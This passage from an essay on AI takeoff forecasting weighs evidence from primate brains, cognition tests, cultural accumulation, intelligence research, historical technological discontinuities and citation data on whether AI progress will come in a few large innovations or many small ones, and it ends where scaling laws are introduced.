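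Herculano-Houzel's chapter in *In the Light of Evolution* (2013) uses the same rule to predict 28 billion neurons for the chimpanzee and 33 billion for the gorilla. For the cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer largely responsible for perception, language and planning, Neuroscience News' *Total Number of Neurons, Not Enlarged Prefrontal Region* gives her figures of 16 billion in humans, 9 billion in gorillas and 6 to 7 billion in chimpanzees. Elephants have more neurons than humans, but few of them are in the cortex. *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014) reports 257 billion, of which 251 billion were in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps to control movement.

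Based on these numbers, the human brain is an ordinary primate brain made larger. Tightly packed neurons are a design advantage, but chimpanzees have them too, so they can't explain the difference between the species. The remaining difference is that humans have about three times as many neurons overall as chimpanzees and two and a half times as many in the cortex, which resembles added hardware more than a new algorithm.

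The counts are approximate, however, and may miss changes in how neurons connect. *The uniqueness of the human brain* cites three studies whose average counts for the human cortex range from 10 to 21 billion neurons. Researchers also disagree about the prefrontal cortex, the region behind the forehead that is active in planning. *No relative expansion of the number of prefrontal neurons* (2016) found that it contains about 8% of cortical neurons in both humans and other primates. *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers* cites an older measurement of its size, in which it makes up nearly 30% of the human neocortex (the largest part of the cortex) and 17% of the chimpanzee's.

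Brain size also doesn't explain the timing of human achievements. Herculano-Houzel estimated that Neanderthals and their predecessor *Homo heidelbergensis* had between 76 and 90 billion neurons, which is within the modern human range. Neanderthals never took up farming, and modern humans lived for well over 100,000 years before they started. Almost all the achievements that now separate humans from chimpanzees came later, without any comparable change in the brain.

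Herculano-Houzel suggested that ability could rise much faster than the number of neurons, because neurons work in combination, and that it might jump at certain thresholds. Nobody has shown where such a threshold lies. AI Impacts doubts that a similar effect would surprise AI developers, because if extra hardware brought outsized gains, they would already be using enormous amounts of it by the time they approached human-level AI. A jump would then require some other change that suddenly made extra hardware useful.

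### Young children and apes on the same tests

If humans had evolved a generally better way of thinking, even small children should outdo apes on most mental tasks. *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (Herrmann, Call and colleagues, 2007) tested this on 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. The children had been talking for about a year and had no schooling. Each child and ape spent three to five hours on the same 16 tasks. The physical tasks involved space, quantities and causes, such as keeping track of a reward under a moving cup. The social tasks involved learning from a demonstration, communicating, and working out what another person saw or intended. The table gives the percentage of correct responses.

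| Tasks | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68 | 68 | 59 |
| Locating a hidden reward by its noise | 85 | 61 | 56 |
| Reaching a reward with a stick | 23 | 74 | 38 |
| All social tasks | 74 | 36 | 33 |
| Solving a problem after a demonstration | 86 | 10 | 7 |
| Communication | 72 | 57 | 55 |
| Following gaze and reading intentions | 65 | 40 | 36 |

Children and chimpanzees did equally well overall on the physical tasks, but the children scored twice as high on the social ones. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that humans evolved special skills for learning from one another, and that children later use them to acquire their other skills.

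The social gap depends heavily on one short test, learning from a demonstration, which had only three trials per participant but counts for a third of the social score. Without it, the averages would be about 69% for children and 49% for chimpanzees, a gap roughly half the original size.

Although chimpanzees and children scored equally on the physical tasks overall, chimpanzees were much better with the stick, while children were better at judging causes they could not see, such as food rattling in a closed cup. Herrmann and colleagues acknowledged that humans might therefore specialise in understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's intentions. That would be much closer to the few-insights view. Yudkowsky used the insight into causality as his unit when he estimated how many insights were missing.

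It is also unclear how well the tests detect general ability. *The lemur baseline* reports that lemurs, monkeys and apes did not differ on the social tasks and differed only partly on the physical ones, although a chimpanzee's brain weighs about 200 times as much as a mouse lemur's. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports that ravens do about as well as great apes on a similar set of tests. If the tests hardly separate animals with such different brains, equal scores for children and chimpanzees are weak evidence that their general ability is equal. The children were also at the start of their development, while the chimpanzees were ten years old on average.

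In an experiment published in *Science* in 2025, Hanna Schleihauf and colleagues gave chimpanzees clues about which of two boxes held food. The chimpanzees changed their choice when stronger evidence favoured the other box, and they discounted a clue once they had seen that it was misleading. The basic ability to weigh evidence therefore probably predates humans, so it can't be what sets them apart.

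### Culture as the main cause

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argued in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) that humans owe their dominance mainly to accumulated culture. His evidence includes explorers who starved in places where local people lived well. In 1861 Robert Burke and William Wills died in the Australian interior after eating nardoo, a fern whose spore cases the Yandruwandha people knew how to prepare safely. The explorers had the same kind of brain as the Yandruwandha but lacked their knowledge, which had built up over thousands of years. Henrich also pointed to Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from the mainland more than 10,000 years ago. Its few thousand inhabitants gradually stopped making bone tools and catching fish. He attributed this to how few people anyone could learn from, though some archaeologists dispute that explanation.

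Hanson gave a similar account in *Debating Yudkowsky*. Chimpanzees have some culture, but culture brings only minor benefits until it has enough support. Language made human culture more precise and easier to pass on, and free hands and wide travel made it more useful. He thinks these changes can explain the result without a large advance in brain architecture.

A simple calculation shows how such a threshold can arise. Suppose each generation passes on a share p of its skills and invents n new ones. The stock of skills settles at n/(1 − p), which is twice what one generation invents at p = 0.5, ten times at p = 0.9 and a hundred times at p = 0.99. Now suppose existing skills help people invent, so each generation adds new skills equal to a share q of the stock instead of a fixed number. The stock then shrinks if p + q is below 1 and grows without limit if it is above 1. A slight difference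 between two species in how well their members learn from one another could therefore make one species' stock of skills grow while the other's shrinks.

Supporters of the few-insights view can reply that the capacity for culture is itself a compact innovation. Some chimpanzees have been exposed to human culture and could not absorb it. In the 1970s the psychologist Herbert Terrace arranged for people to raise a chimpanzee, Nim, from infancy and teach him sign language. Nim learned about 125 signs, but his utterances hardly grew longer and showed no grammar. Hanson had argued that chimpanzees fail to hold even simple jobs because most animals refuse orders and people have domesticated very few species. That may explain why a chimpanzee would not work, but it does not as easily explain why Nim never learned to form a sentence despite trying to communicate for years.

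Nobody knows how compact the capacity for culture is. It may rest on one change, such as a motive to share attention and goals with others, that led to language and teaching. It may equally be a bundle of separate changes to vocal control, memory, patience, the length of childhood and the ability to guess what others think. Herrmann and colleagues mention that domestic dogs do worse than chimpanzees on physical tasks but better on social ones. Social skills can evidently change a good deal in a few tens of thousands of years without a general improvement in thinking.

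If the capacity for culture is compact, the human case fits the intermediate position well. A modest change would have made learning much more effective, and performance would then have improved area by area over tens of thousands of years as people accumulated cultural content. It is less clear that AI systems can still make the same gain, because language models already learn from much of what people have written and developers can copy a trained network exactly. According to Open Philanthropy's notes, Hanson thinks a large community of communicating AI systems might advance faster through something like cultural evolution, but he cautions that computers have long been able to share knowledge easily.

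Human evolution is also a poor guide to how far one AI developer could get ahead of its rivals, because chimpanzees could not copy human culture or trade with humans. Hanson expects rival AI developers to copy and trade with one another.

### What evolution was selecting for

Another objection is that natural selection has favoured animals for surviving and leaving offspring, never for scientific ability. AI Impacts points out that humans are not clearly much better than earlier hominids (members of the human and great ape family) at what selection rewarded in the short term. Early humans were a fairly rare species. Humans' ability to do science was a by-product that went unused for most of their history.

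An ability that nobody is trying to improve can rise suddenly when something it depends on changes. AI researchers, however, measure the abilities they want and change their systems to increase them. AI Impacts infers that selecting directly for human-like success would probably have produced an animal with a chimpanzee-sized brain and somewhat weaker versions of human abilities. If so, the path from ape to scientist would have had many useful intermediate steps, and the apparent jump is weak evidence about research that aims at those abilities directly.

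But the same premise supports Yudkowsky's point that evolution left the brain with a lot of room for improvement, since humans may be the first animals even barely capable of doing science. The premise does not show whether the improvements would come in a few large steps or many small ones.

### The general factor in human test scores

The common factor in human abilities, the first of Yudkowsky's reasons, is well established. Scores rise together even on tests with little obvious in common, such as vocabulary and mental rotation. The British psychologist Charles Spearman explained this in 1904 with a *general factor*, usually written g. In the simplest version of his model, each person's score on test i is

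score_i = a_i · g + s_i,

where g is the person's level on the general factor, a_i (the loading) measures how strongly the test depends on it, and s_i is everything specific to that test, including luck. If scores and g are on a standard scale and the specific parts are independent, the correlation between tests i and j is a_i × a_j. Researchers measure all the correlations and look for the loadings that reproduce them best.

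For example, suppose every pair of tests correlates at 0.4. Each loading is then about 0.63, because 0.63 × 0.63 is about 0.4. The square of a loading is the share of a test's variance that g explains, so g explains 40% and the other 60% is specific to the test. In real sets of varied tests, the general factor usually explains between 40% and 50% of the variance. The psychologist John Carroll reanalysed more than 460 data sets in 1993 and found a general factor in almost all of them, along with several narrower factors, such as memory and speed.

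Spearman thought g might be a kind of mental energy. If performance on every task depended mostly on one mechanism, improving that mechanism would raise performance everywhere, as the few-insights view predicts. However, a factor like g only summarizes correlations, and several quite different causes can produce the same correlations.

Hanson offered three explanations for why people's mental abilities are correlated. First, people choose partners of similar ability. Someone good with words may marry someone good with numbers, and their children inherit both advantages, so abilities that rest on separate genes become correlated. Second, abilities complement each other, so being good at one task helps with others. Third, abilities depend on a shared resource, such as some feature of brain chemistry that affects every region. A better blood supply would help every part of a brain, however many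 parts it had, much as a better electricity supply helps every factory in a city.

Godfrey Thomson, another British psychologist, had shown in 1916 that g could appear without any common cause. If a mind has 1,000 independent elements and each test draws on a random 400 of them, two tests will share about 160 elements, and their scores will correlate at 160/400, or 0.4. This is the correlation from the example above, so factor analysis gives the same g and 40%. But improving any one element would hardly change a person's scores.

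In 2006 Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed *mutualism*, in which separate abilities help each other to grow during childhood. A good memory helps a child learn words, and a larger vocabulary makes it easier to remember things. When growth ends, each ability in their model reaches the level

x_i = K_i + Σ M_ij · x_j.

K_i is the level that ability i would have reached alone, and M_ij is the boost it receives from each point of ability j. If there are ten abilities, the K values are independent and have equal variance across people, and every M is 0.07, then any two final abilities correlate at about 0.42, although the model has no general factor, only links between abilities.

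In this example of the mutualism model, raising a single K by one point eventually raises that ability by 1.1 points and each of the other nine by about 0.2. Strengthening all the links from 0.07 to 0.08 instead raises every ability by about a third if the abilities start out equal. A mind with many separate parts could therefore gain a lot from a single change, provided that the change affected how the parts help each other.

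The correlations alone cannot show which explanation is right. Rogier Kievit and colleagues reported some support for mutualism in 2017, after testing 785 people aged 14 to 25 twice. Those with better vocabularies improved more in reasoning, and better reasoners improved more in vocabulary. However, brain-training studies rarely find that practice at one task improves unrelated ones, which counts against mutualism. Genetic studies tend to point to many small causes. In 2018 Jeanne Savage and colleagues linked intelligence to 205 regions of the genome in data from about 270,000 people, and each region had a tiny effect, though many genes could all affect one mechanism.

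The more basic limitation is that g describes differences between people. A powerful feature of brain architecture that every healthy human shares would contribute nothing to g. Similarly, if all the cars in a survey have the same engine design, that design cannot explain why some are faster, even though none could move without it. Hanson noted that there is little reason to think people with high scores have an architectural feature that others lack. He was probably right, but humans may still share one that chimpanzees lack. A strong general factor, which also appears in the test scores of AI models, is therefore compatible with both views.

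### A uniform cortex or evolved modules

In a 1978 essay, the American neurophysiologist Vernon Mountcastle proposed that every part of the neocortex uses the same basic circuit, a narrow column of cells running through its layers. On this *uniform-cortex hypothesis*, one region handles sight and another sound mainly because they receive different inputs. If this is right, a single learning method would cover perception, language and planning, and human evolution would mostly have needed to add more of the same tissue.

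The best-known evidence comes from ferrets. Mriganka Sur's laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology operated on newborn ferrets so that nerves from the eye grew into the pathway that normally carries sound. In 2000 Jitendra Sharma and colleagues there reported that cells in the animals' auditory cortex responded to lines at particular angles, about as selectively as cells in normal visual cortex. Neighbouring cells preferred similar angles, as in normal visual cortex, but the overall map was less orderly.

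Laurie von Melchner, Sarah Pallas and Sur then tested whether the animals could use these signals. They rewired one side of the brain and trained the ferrets to go to one spout for a sound and another for a light, showing the light only to the normal side. When a light appeared where only the rewired side could detect it, the ferrets went to the spout for light. They could also distinguish striped patterns through the rewired pathway, but the stripes had to be coarser than the finest ones a normal ferret can distinguish.

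The experiments show that input strongly influences what a piece of cortex learns to do. But the rewired tissue did not work as well as normal visual cortex, which suggests that some preparation for sight is innate. The experiments were also limited to swapping one sense for another in newborns. Sight and hearing both involve finding patterns in orderly streams of signals, so the results do not show that the same tissue could learn grammar or planning equally well.

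Similar evidence from adults has weakened. Tamar Makin and John Krakauer argued in 2023 that many famous cases of cortical reorganisation, including the ferrets, reveal abilities that a region already had rather than new ones. In 2025 Hunter Schone, Makin and colleagues published brain scans of three people, taken before each had an arm amputated and for up to five years afterwards. The brain's map of the missing hand stayed almost unchanged, although textbooks had taught that the neighbouring map of the face takes over its area. A general learning method may therefore shape the cortex early in life and leave it much less flexible later.

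The anatomy of the cortex is not strictly uniform. A 1980 study found about 147,000 neurons under every square millimetre of cortex in several species, but Herculano-Houzel reports at least a threefold variation among primates. In *Cortical cell and neuron density estimates in one chimpanzee hemisphere* (2016), Collins, Turner and colleagues found that density varied across the 742 places they sampled. They suggest that tightly packed regions preserve detail from a few inputs, while sparser regions with larger neurons combine information from many. This shows that regions specialise, but not that they learn by different methods. The layers of an artificial neural network can differ in size even when one training algorithm adjusts them all.

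Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, founders of modern evolutionary psychology, proposed that the mind consists of many mechanisms, each of which evolved to solve a particular problem, such as choosing a mate or avoiding predators. This hypothesis, called *evolved modularity*, is the opposite of the idea of a uniform cortex. They argued that a purely general learner would face too many possible actions and too little feedback to find the right ones in a lifetime. Solomonoff's and Hutter's methods face the same difficulty in practice.

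Cosmides and Tooby's best-known experiments used a logic puzzle in which people choose which cards to turn over to check whether a rule has been broken. With an abstract rule about letters and numbers, fewer than a quarter of people usually choose correctly. When breaking the rule means taking a benefit without meeting its conditions, such as drinking beer while under age, about three-quarters do. Cosmides and Tooby concluded that humans have an evolved mechanism for detecting cheats. Critics replied that the social versions also make it clearer which cards matter, and that people have far more practice with such rules.

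The brain has specialised regions, in similar places in most people. One patch on the underside of the brain responds strongly to faces, and damage there can leave a person unable to recognise anyone by sight. But a consistent location does not prove that a region's function is innate. The area for written words is in much the same place from one skilled reader to the next, and writing is only about 5,000 years old, too recent for evolution to have built a reading module.

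Studies of face recognition give mixed results, but together they suggest that evolution prepares a location in the brain for the task and experience supplies most of the content. Michael Arcaro, Margaret Livingstone and colleagues reported in 2017 that monkeys raised without seeing faces did not develop the usual face-selective patches in the brain. But in 2020 Apurva Ratan Murty and colleagues found that people blind from birth have a face-selective area in the usual place, which responds when they feel models of faces. Martha Farah and colleagues had earlier described a boy whose brain was damaged in this area when he was one day old. At sixteen he still could not recognise faces, although other regions had had his whole childhood to take over the task.

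In a 2025 study, the International Brain Laboratory, a group of collaborating laboratories, recorded more than 600,000 neurons in 279 brain areas of 139 mice as they turned a wheel to report where they had seen a pattern. Signals about the choice, the movement and the reward appeared across much of the brain. This matches Hanson's remark that a single task may use many modules, but it also suggests that the modules share information widely instead of working separately.

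Even if the cortex were perfectly uniform, it would be only part of the brain. In Herculano-Houzel's counts, it contains 19% of the brain's neurons, while the cerebellum contains 80%. The hippocampus stores new memories, the basal ganglia help to select actions, and the hypothalamus and brainstem control drives such as hunger and fear. These structures are very old. According to *Mixed Signals and Interspecies Variation in the Plasticity of Adult Mammal Brains*, nearly all the structures and cell types in a mouse's brain also exist in primates. The AI researcher Steven Byrnes, among others, combines the two hypotheses by proposing that the cortex is a fairly general learner and that many specific instincts elsewhere in the brain guide what it learns.

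The size of the genome is also compatible with both. It has about three billion letters at two bits each, or roughly 750 megabytes, while the brain has around 100 trillion connections. The genome is therefore too small to specify each connection, and must rely on general rules for growth and learning. But 750 megabytes is as large as many complicated programs, so the genome also has ample room for thousands of specialised mechanisms.

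### How this evidence relates to the three questions

Research on the cortex suggests that a fairly general method does much of the learning, alongside a good deal of innate preparation and control. This is mainly evidence about whether the learning method is simple. Studies of culture and specialised brain regions address whether the resulting mind is simple, and they mostly suggest that it is not. An adult's abilities depend on a great deal of learned content, much of which no individual could have discovered alone.

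Only the comparison with chimpanzees bears on whether the remaining improvements are few and large, and it does so indirectly. The comparison makes it plausible that a modest change in how a species learns can eventually multiply what it produces. But such a change happened once, the gains took a very long time to appear, and AI systems that learn from human writing may already have much of the benefit. The size of the improvements still missing from AI depends on what existing systems lack, which cannot be determined from chimpanzee or human brains.

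## Evidence from the history of invention and research

The size of past improvements in other technologies can also help us judge how large the missing improvements in AI might be. Unless sudden leaps are common in the history of invention, anyone who expects a compact cognitive innovation to have a huge effect in AI needs a reason to think that intelligence is an exception.

### Measuring jumps in years

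AI Impacts, a group that researches the likely course of AI, looked for such leaps in its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated until 2020). The investigation covers 38 measures of progress in about 21 areas, from the height of buildings to the strength of chess programs. It defines a *discontinuity* as an advance far above the earlier trend, and measures its size by how many years early the advance came. Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year. A new machine then reaches 800. The extra 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate, but they took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years.

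The researchers called a jump large if it was worth at least 100 years of past progress, and robust if the earlier trend was clear enough to show that the new point did not fit it. Twenty of the 38 measures had at least one jump of ten years or more. Of the 88 such jumps, 39 were large. But many of the historical records were patchy, and only ten events produced a jump that was both large and robust. The table lists six of them.

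| Event | Change in the record | Years of past progress |
|---|---|---|
| The *Great Eastern*, a passenger ship (1858) | About five times the weight of any earlier ship | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph cable (1858) | A short message took hours instead of more than a week | 2,085 |
| Paris Gun, a German artillery piece (1918) | Shells rose about 25 miles instead of about 1 | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight (1919) | About four times as fast as the fastest liner | 351 |
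| First nuclear weapons (1945) | About 4,500 times as powerful as TNT by weight, up from about twice | About 7,000 |
| The superconductor YBa2Cu3O7 (1987) | Worked at over 90 kelvin instead of about 30 | 140 |

Several of these jumps depended little on new ideas. The best explanation Grace (2020) found for the *Great Eastern*, in *Discontinuous progress in history*, was that its designer, Isambard Kingdom Brunel, thought the ship would be good. It never filled its holds and lost money for years. Armies could probably have built something like the Paris Gun earlier, but nobody wanted a gun too inaccurate to hit a target smaller than a city.

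Transatlantic flight shows how gradual progress can cause a sudden jump. Aeroplanes had been getting faster and flying further since 1903, but they could not affect the record for the fastest Atlantic crossing until one could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. When one could, years of gains in speed improved the record all at once. Similarly, if people will hand a job to an AI system only once it reaches a minimum level of reliability, small improvements could add up unnoticed until a system reaches that level. Its usefulness would then jump without any large discovery.

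### How common the jumps are

On average, large robust jumps accounted for about 14% of the total progress on a measure, or 38% on the measures that had at least one. This partly supports Hanson, who told AI Impacts that the biggest jumps in the record of the best locomotives since about 1800 were a small fraction of the total progress. The 14% is probably too high for technology in general, because the researchers looked for cases that seemed likely to contain jumps. Even so, Grace found more jumps than she had expected.

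Nuño Sempere, a forecaster who contributed to AI Impacts' research, used a less selective sample in *a prior for technological discontinuities*. He judged that 12 of 50 technologies had gone through a big jump at some point. He guessed that perhaps four would meet AI Impacts' stricter standard, and a commenter replied that even four might be too many. Sempere made these judgements quickly. For example, he counted the transistor because of a type invented in 1959, but the economist William Nordhaus's data on the cost of computing show almost no change of pace around that date.

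The number of jumps varies greatly with the type of measure. Sixteen of AI Impacts' measures describe a single feature of a product, such as the size of a ship, and these averaged 4.6 jumps each, while the other 22 averaged 0.7. Grace also found that measures of a single feature jumped more than measures of how well something does its main job, such as the amount of cotton a worker can clean in a day. AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* suggests that this is because people work hardest at improving what they care about most, so they find the small improvements and leave less room for a big one. A productivity advantage is a measure of how well something does its main job, since it concerns useful work for a given amount of time or money.

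Neither of the two AI measures in the collection jumped even ten years ahead of its previous trend. The ratings of the best chess programs rose smoothly from 1984 to 2018. AlexNet, the neural network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012 and helped start the deep learning boom, was only a few years ahead of the previous trend, although that trend covered only two years.

The faster progress that follows a jump may matter more than the size of the jump itself. The rate of progress changed sharply in fifteen of the 38 measures, and in fourteen of these, at least one such change coincided with a jump. The record temperature for superconductors had risen by about 0.4 kelvin a year before YBa2Cu3O7 and rose by 5.7 kelvin a year afterwards. The doubling time of European book production fell from 104 years to 43 after the invention of the printing press. Grace cautioned that she had noticed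 this pattern at a glance and had not tested it. A new method of learning could likewise bring a modest gain at first and much faster progress later, as the intermediate position predicts.

### The "one algorithm" argument

People who hold the few-insights view can reply to these averages that intelligence may be simpler than most technologies. AI Impacts calls this the "one algorithm" argument. A simple technology should take only a few steps to discover, perhaps one. If it is also very valuable, each step must bring an enormous gain.

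AI Impacts lists some reasons why people think intelligence is simple in this sense. Evolution produced it relatively quickly. A wide range of intellectual work may require little more than the mental moves needed for the board game Go and some way of coping with more varied situations. And deep learning may already be the algorithm for intelligence, needing only more hardware and some adjustment. That would weaken the case for a future jump, because progress would then probably follow the growth of hardware.

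The counterargument is that people have invented many simple things, but large jumps have been rare. Even if simple inventions cause more jumps than complicated ones, the chance in any one case would be low. AI Impacts would find the argument for a jump compelling if there were strong reason to think that intelligence is unusually simple even among inventions, and if there were evidence, missed in its own search, that very simple inventions tend to cause jumps. In *Will AI see sudden progress?*, Grace (2018) wrote that she found none of the arguments for a jump very compelling, but that she was probably missing something, since many people who had thought about the question disagreed with her.

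There is less evidence for the counterargument than there seems to be. The counterargument depends on how often simple inventions cause jumps, but AI Impacts did not sort its cases by simplicity. Grace listed as unanswered the closely related question of whether jumps come more often from insights than from pushing known methods further. Individual cases support both sides. The recipe for the superconductor has four elements, and the material worked at about three times the temperature that physicists had considered the limit a few years earlier. Penicillin is also easy to describe, but AI Impacts found no jump of ten years or more in American deaths from syphilis when doctors started using it. An older drug already worked nearly as well, although it was much more unpleasant to take.

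An invention's advantage depends on how much better it is than the next best alternative. The economic historian Robert Fogel estimated in 1964 that the American economy of 1890 would have been less than 5% smaller without railways, because canals and wagons could have done much of the same work. Similarly, the advantage of a compact cognitive innovation would depend on how much it improved on what AI developers can achieve by scaling up and refining their existing methods.

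### How the value of inventions is distributed

Hanson claims that most of the value of innovation comes from many small innovations. This is harder to check than it sounds, because a few inventions can each be worth far more than any of the others, whether or not those few account for most of the total value.

The share of total value that comes from the best inventions depends on how quickly inventions get rarer as they get more valuable. Suppose inventions worth ten times as much are 20 times as rare. A country might then have 400 inventions worth $1 million each, 20 worth $10 million each and one worth $100 million. The best invention would make up only 14% of the total value, and the $1 million inventions would make up 57%. If inventions worth ten times as much were only five times as rare, the country might have 25, five and one at the same three values. The best invention would then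 make up 57% of the total, and the $1 million inventions 14%.

The available figures suggest that the returns to invention are heavily concentrated. In 2000 the economists F. M. Scherer and Dietmar Harhoff compared eight sets of data on inventions by companies and universities. The most valuable 10% of the inventions brought in between 48% and 93% of the total returns, depending on the data set. In most data on individual inventions, a minority of large successes earns more than all the rest combined, which contradicts Hanson's claim if taken literally.

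But these figures leave out most small improvements, since firms rarely patent or separately sell a slightly better way to arrange a factory. Studies that track an industry's costs do include their effects. Samuel Hollander found in 1965 that minor technical changes at DuPont's rayon plants had together cut costs by more than the major ones. In 2019 Daniel Garcia-Macia, Chang-Tai Hsieh and Peter Klenow used records of American businesses from 1983 to 2013 to estimate the sources of productivity growth. They attributed most of it to improvements in existing products rather than to new kinds of product, and more to firms improving their own products than to firms displacing a competitor's. Such improvements are not always small, so their result supports Hanson only indirectly.

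The evidence therefore supports a weaker version of his claim, which is that no single innovation provides more than a small part of an economy's progress. It doesn't show that small innovations outweigh large ones in every field. If returns to AI research were as concentrated as the returns in Scherer and Harhoff's data, about ten of 100 future ideas would supply between half and nine-tenths of the gain. Gains would then be more concentrated than in Hanson's picture of intelligence, but a developer who secretly had one of those ten ideas would still lack the other nine.

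### Hanson's citation test

In 2018 Hanson suggested using citations to test whether a few huge advances drive progress in machine learning more than in other fields. Important papers usually receive more citations than minor ones, so if they do, a few papers should receive an unusually large share of the field's citations. Hanson expected no such difference, because citations seemed to follow the same pattern in every field. Yudkowsky had pointed to AlphaGo Zero, a program that mastered Go without studying human games, as an example of a very large jump. Hanson replied that one such jump is weak evidence about how often they happen, just as one big earthquake should hardly change anyone's estimate of how often big earthquakes happen, although two in a row would be stronger evidence.

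This idea goes back to *Universality of citation distributions* (Radicchi, Fortunato and Castellano, 2008), a study of 14 fields. It divided each paper's citations by the average for the paper's field and year. An aerospace engineering paper with 20 citations scored 3.5, and a developmental biology paper with 100 scored 2.6, because biologists cite each other much more. After this adjustment, the fields' citations followed nearly the same curve, a lognormal distribution (one in which the logarithms of the values form a bell curve). The fitted curve implies that the top 1% of papers receive about 12% of all citations, the top 10% about 44%, and the bottom half about 13%.

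Hanson told AI Impacts that the few most-cited papers receive a relatively small share of citations. This is true of the top 1%, but not of a somewhat larger group. *Universality of citation distributions for academic institutions and journals* (2014) reports that the most-cited 25% of an institution's papers receive about 75% of the citations to its papers.

The fields are also less alike than Hanson assumed. Waltman, van Eck and van Raan (2011), in *Universality of citation distributions revisited*, extended the comparison to 184 fields. They found the score that put a paper in the top 10% of science as a whole, then calculated the share of each field's papers that reached it. If all fields followed one curve, chance alone would have put about 13 fields below 9% or above 11%, but 55 fell outside that range. The share ranged from 7% in crystallography to 14% in research on paper and wood.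 Much of the variation came from uncited papers, which Radicchi and colleagues had left out.

The differences were much larger when Waltman and colleagues counted citations over three years instead of ten. This is a problem for Hanson's test, because he said it should work even if machine learning had become lumpy only in the previous five years. Over such a short period, a field can look unusual for reasons unrelated to the size of its discoveries.

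Hanson acknowledged another weakness, which is that researchers may cite a paper according to its rank within its field rather than the size of its advance. Suppose the three best ideas in one field improve results by 3%, 2% and 1%, while those in another improve them a hundredfold, tenfold and twofold. If researchers in both fields cite the best idea most, the next best somewhat less, and so on, the citations will look identical. Hanson thought it would be surprising if researchers cited papers this way, and wanted evidence before believing it. However, papers with many citations tend to attract more because they are well known, which could produce similar curves in fields with very different discoveries. Hanson suggested that data on the value of patents in different fields would be a more direct test.

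Some later evidence suggests that citations are more concentrated among papers that use AI. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024) compares these papers with others in the same sciences. The top 20% of the papers that use AI receive about 80% of that group's citations, and citations are more unequal in this group than among the other papers in every field studied. But most of these papers apply AI to subjects such as biology or physics, so the result is weak evidence about the size of advances in machine learning itself.

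Machine-learning papers also rank high in *Nature*'s 2025 list of the most-cited papers of the century. The AlexNet paper came eighth, according to the University of Toronto's *Four papers authored by U of T scholars*. But high citation counts don't show that a field's citations are unusually concentrated in a few papers. A field that publishes an enormous number of papers will produce some with enormous counts even if its citations are spread in the ordinary way, which is why Radicchi and colleagues divided each paper's count by its field's average. A proper test would compare machine learning with other fields after that adjustment and over a long enough period. Even a clear result would be weak evidence unless someone also showed that citations track the size of an advance and not just its rank.

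### Nuclear weapons as the exception

People who expect a jump in AI often mention nuclear weapons, the largest of the ten cases that AI Impacts found. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from half the power of TNT to about twice its power, weight for weight, doubling about every 500 years. The bombs of 1945 were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. At the old pace, explosives would have taken more than 5,000 years to reach that power. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* uses a fuller set of data and estimates about 7,000 years, or more than 3,000 under other assumptions about the trend.

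Grace (2015), in *What's up with nuclear weapons?*, attributed the jump mainly to physics. Nuclear reactions release roughly a hundred thousand times as much energy per kilogram as chemical ones, with almost nothing in between. A bomb also needs a minimum amount of material to sustain a chain reaction, so she argued that the first bombs could not have been weak. A reader objected that engineers can make weak nuclear bombs, and that the United States later built one with the power of only 10 tons of TNT. Even that bomb was hundreds of times as powerful as its own weight in TNT, so the jump remains.

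The comparison with AI therefore depends on whether intelligence has a similar gap, with some undiscovered principle of thinking far more powerful than anything in current systems and no useful intermediate steps. Physicists could calculate the size of the nuclear gap before anyone built a bomb. Steam engines, by contrast, came before the theory that explained their limits. Thomas Savery patented one in 1698, but Sadi Carnot did not work out the theoretical limit on their efficiency until 1824, so engineers had to improve the early, very wasteful engines mostly by trial and error. AI research has no theory that reveals a gap like the nuclear one, and its history so far looks more like that of the steam engine.

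Nuclear weapons were a jump in explosive power, but they do not seem to have made it cheaper at first. AI Impacts estimates that in 1946 each additional bomb cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent in 2014 prices, or $111,000 with the development programme included. A ton of TNT had cost about $10,500 in 1920. The savings came later, and American plans from 2013 imply a cost of about $400 per ton. These figures are rough, and the price of TNT leaves out the rest of a conventional bomb. The comparison also ignores the military value of destroying a city with one aircraft.

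Grace (2015) points out in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* that Yudkowsky's own nuclear analogy described how a pile of uranium goes quickly from almost inert to extremely reactive as people add more of it. Below a certain size, each split atom causes fewer than one further split on average, and the reaction dies out. Above that size, the reaction grows by itself. The analogy is for feedback in AI research, where AI helps improve AI, and it does not require any single addition to the pile to be large.

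The most serious objection to using history as a guide is that people did the research in every case AI Impacts studied, whereas AI systems could do their own. The rarity of jumps in progress among ships and bridges might therefore be weak evidence about AI. AI Impacts replies that feedback loops are common but very rarely grow fast enough, for long enough, to dominate everything else. Writing, printing and computers all made research easier, but research still depended on the number of capable people available to do it. That reply is weaker for AI that could replace those people, because their scarcity limited the earlier loops.

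However, the objection applies mainly to the speed of progress, since automated researchers could make small improvements faster without making any one of them larger. The history of invention is still relevant to the size of individual ideas, and it makes it unlikely, though not unprecedented, that a single idea would multiply overall productivity by itself.

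## Experiments on which innovations made language models more efficient

Other inventions are only indirect evidence about AI. Language models allow a more direct test, because researchers can remove an innovation from a model, retrain the model, and measure how much more compute it needs to do equally well.

### Scaling laws and compute-equivalent gain

Developers usually judge pre-training by *loss*, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in text it has not seen. A *scaling law* is a formula that predicts the loss from the size of the model and the amount of training text. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published the best-known one in 2022:

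L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N is the number of weights (parameters) in the model, and D is the number of tokens it trains on. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited model size and unlimited training text, since nobody can predict text perfectly. The other letters are constants that researchers fit to the results of many training runs.

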